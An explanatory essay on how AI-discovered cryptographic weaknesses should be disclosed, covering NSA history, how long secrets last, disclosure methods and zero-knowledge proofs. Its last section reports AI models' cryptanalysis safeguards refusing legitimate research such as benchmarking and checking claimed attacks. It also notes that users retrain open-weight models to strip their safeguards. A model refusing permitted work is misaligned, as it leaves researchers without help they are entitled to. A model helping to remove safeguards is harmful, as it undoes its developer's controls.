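Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, gives two reasons to distrust the government. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications while government agencies held keys that could unlock them. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the government eventually dropped the plan. In 2013 documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the agency had secretly tried to weaken cryptography, including by influencing a NIST standard called Dual_EC_DRBG. Programs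 used this standard to generate random numbers for making keys, and anyone who could predict those numbers could work out the keys. NIST later withdrew the standard.

Both cases show that the NSA has sometimes put its ability to read messages ahead of the public's security. They are only indirect evidence of what it would do with a weakness reported by a company, because neither involved one. According to VandeHei, though, the agency issued its December warning sooner than even the companies expected. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to exploit the new weaknesses quietly for years. VandeHei also writes that no other federal agency has the staff and skill to test the leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

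Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, concludes that open research and responsible disclosure are both essential. The NSA could still have a role. A company could send a finding to the NSA and a defensive body on the same day, with a fixed date for warning the public. The NSA would still get the information early but could not delay the warning on its own.

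### How soon someone else finds the same thing

The two sides disagree mainly about how long a finding would stay secret. A rival laboratory that steals a weakness it would have found within three months anyway saves only three months. The theft does far more damage if the rival would otherwise have needed ten years, and Goldwasser's argument is then much weaker.

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such discoveries don't stay secret for long. But the companies haven't said how far apart the discoveries were, and a gap of six months would be much weaker evidence for this than a gap of a week. Both also had powerful unreleased models, a great deal of computing power and the same published research to start from. A laboratory with a weaker model might take much longer.

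It also matters whether they found the same weaknesses, which they haven't disclosed. Ecologists use a method that helps to explain why. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In an invented example, each company finds four weaknesses and m of these are the same. The estimated number that such models could find is then

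4 × 4 / m.

If both companies found the same four weaknesses, the estimated total is 4. Another laboratory will then probably find them too, so they won't stay secret, but replacing the affected systems removes most of the danger. If only one weakness is the same, the estimate is 16. Any particular weakness may then stay secret longer, but a third laboratory could easily find one that neither company knows about. The method assumes that the two searches were independent. Similar models probably find similar weaknesses, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

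Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way for a future quantum computer to attack elliptic-curve cryptography with about a tenth of the resources previously needed. Elliptic-curve cryptography is an older public-key method that protects cryptocurrencies and many other systems, and no existing quantum computer can break it. On 31 March 2026, Google published its estimate of what the attack would need but withheld the circuits, the detailed sequences of operations that a quantum computer would carry out.

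André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, matched them in 63 days, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026). The table compares the circuits for the main step of the attack, adding two points on a curve. A qubit is the quantum version of a bit, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes.

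| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Gidney explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the secret was never very safe. The step that needs the most computing resources is a multiplication, and Google had already published a better way to do it in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and worked out the rest. Research groups can't easily keep a result secret when their other publications use the same techniques.

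Gidney also thinks announcing a secret solution helps others find it. People who know a solution exists don't waste time wondering whether to look, and the announcement could increase the number of people working on the problem a hundredfold. If each of them has the same small chance of success each day, the search takes about a hundredth of the time, so a secret that would have lasted 16 years lasts about two months.

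The DES team kept its secret for about 16 years, partly because outsiders didn't know it existed and only a few dozen researchers worked in the field. Neither condition protects the December findings. AI also lets a laboratory expand its search by buying more computing power instead of waiting for universities to train more cryptographers. The attack on HAWK cost only about $100,000, so any organisation with a model that good could afford many such searches.

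It is uncertain how soon other countries will have such models. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI is 90 days behind American AI. Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects open-weight models, which anyone can download, to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz thinks 12 months is more likely. These are guesses about general ability, and the lag in cryptanalysis could be different.

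Suppose an American laboratory could find a weakness L months before a foreign one will. If the American laboratory finds it and warns people, they have L months to upgrade. If it stops its research, the foreign laboratory still finds the weakness on the same date, but nobody gets a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need up to seven months to upgrade their own systems, so a 90-day lead would be too short even for them, while 12 months would be enough.

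If a foreign agency steals the finding the day it is discovered, the agency has it L months earlier than it otherwise would, and the warning comes too late to help. Continuing the research is therefore a good idea only if the companies can protect what they find. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause while they improve their security, but a poor one for an indefinite pause, because the risk that someone else finds the weakness grows every month.

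By early December, Anthropic's pause had lasted nearly two months, which is most of a 90-day lead. Anthropic could make up some of the lost time quickly, because its general models presumably kept improving during the pause. Mowshowitz also sees a danger in catching up quickly, because if the companies resumed after a long pause, they might break several things in quick succession, with little time to fix each one.

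### Ways to disclose a break

Researchers who find a weakness in cryptography that people already use can disclose it in several ways.

| Method | Who learns what | What outsiders can check | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone learns the attack | Everything | MD5 |
| Delay until migration | Designers and vendors learn the attack first, the public later | Nothing until publication | Megamos Crypto car keys |
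| Warning without details | Everyone learns that a weakness exists | Nothing | The December announcements |
| Trusted panel | The panel learns the attack, the public its verdict | The panel's membership and past record | CIRG, so far only on published work |
| Proof without the method | Everyone learns that an attack of a certain cost exists | The exact claim in the proof | Google's quantum circuits |

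Full publication gives defenders the most information, but many of them don't act on it. The Flame malware was still exploiting the weakness in MD5 at least six years after researchers had published a break. Organisations that acted on the published warning were safe, but others ignored it without excuse, and their users suffered.

Delaying publication until everyone has upgraded could mean waiting decades when the mathematics is used worldwide, and many people would need to know the secret to carry out the upgrade. If 100 people know it and each has a 99% chance of keeping it for a year, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Anthropic briefed only a limited group about its main lattice paper, but the title leaked within two weeks. In the Megamos case, the court and the settlement delayed the paper for two years, but many of the cars still had the flaw when it was published.

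A warning without details works best when people already know what to switch to, as they did in December. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare wrote on X that "we can't give you all the details yet", but he told people to upgrade (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). According to Reuters, the December announcement prompted Google and the software organisation Mozilla to speed up their own plans and set off a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin.

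This method's weakness is that readers have to trust whoever issues the warning. Babbush and Neven note that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim about breaking it can do damage even if false. A company or government that gives a vague warning also can't easily tell people how much to spend on acting quickly.

A trusted panel could fix part of this by publishing a few facts about an attack, such as how many bits of security it removes and whether anyone could run it today. CIRG's assessment of the lattice attack included these facts, but Anthropic had published that attack, so others could check the panel's work. CIRG has not published an assessment of a secret attack. A US clearance rule could also prevent some of CIRG's foreign members from seeing the findings they were supposed to judge. If only Americans with clearances could take part,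 the panel would probably have less credibility abroad, where many of the affected users live.

### Proving an attack without revealing it

Google used a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose a person who can't distinguish red from green holds one ball of each colour, and a friend claims that the balls are different colours. The holder puts both balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who couldn't see a difference would have to guess, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 right answers, the holder can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

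*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), the paper behind the estimate, describes Google's proof. A program takes a secret circuit as input and checks whether the circuit adds points on the curve correctly for 9,000 random inputs. The proof shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size that passes this test. A circuit that was wrong for one input in 1,000 would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing (0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰). The paper says that being right on most inputs is enough for the attack.

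The proof covers only this circuit. It doesn't show that anyone can build the quantum computer, or confirm Google's estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish the whole attack in a few minutes. That estimate depends on assumptions about hardware, which readers have to judge in the usual way.

Readers also have to trust the software that checks the proof. Two weeks after Google published its proof, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described how Trail of Bits had exploited several bugs to forge a better one. According to Ivezic, the forged proof was for a circuit with fewer qubits than Google's and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible for this calculation. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. A forger could instead have claimed a small, believable improvement, which would have been much harder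 to notice.

Babbush and Neven had urged other research teams to follow Google's example. After Schrottenloher's result, Gidney concluded that the benefits were negligible and that researchers "should just publish openly". He added that criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the method. The same objection applies to the December announcements, which named two companies that hold secret attacks.

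Gidney's conclusion makes sense for quantum attacks, because nobody can use them until someone builds the machine, and defenders need good estimates of when to upgrade. It is less convincing for an attack that runs on an ordinary computer, where even two months of secrecy could protect people who upgrade in time. Proving that such an attack works can also be simpler, because its finder can solve a public puzzle set by someone else and anyone can check the answer. An attack that is too slow to run, like the one on seven-round AES, produces no answer to check, so outsiders would need some other kind of proof.

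### Limits on what models will do

AI companies can also restrict who uses their best models and what the models will help with. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, which found the attacks on HAWK and seven-round AES. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their new safeguards would apply to internal models as well as commercial ones. Safeguards on internal models could stop an employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, from developing an attack without permission.

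Safeguards also block legitimate work. They prevented Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 on their benchmark, although most of its 191 schemes had lost a competition and had few if any users, so the public has no independent measurement of how well those two models break ciphers. Saarinen relied on AI models to check a claimed attack on HAWK, and CIRG relied on them to assess the quantum attack on lattices. A strict filter could have blocked both efforts, because a request to check an attack looks much like a request to develop one.

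The two companies say they want to prevent new attacks on "widely used cryptography", which is narrower than refusing all cryptanalysis. But they would have to decide whether the filter should block work on a weakened version of a popular cipher, or on a little-used scheme that relies on the same mathematics as a popular one. Designers learn a lot from studying both. The companies could give verified researchers fuller access, but they or the government would then have to decide who qualifies, and might leave out researchers outside the United States.

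None of these limits apply to open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Users can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. In Fluri and colleagues' tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 broke about three-quarters as many schemes as Claude Mythos 5 among those with known practical attacks, but well under half as many among the rest.

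Restricting the best models still makes new attacks harder to find, but this effect will shrink as open models improve. In the meantime, when a commercial model refuses a request, a researcher or criminal may turn to an open one, which will probably do the job less well.
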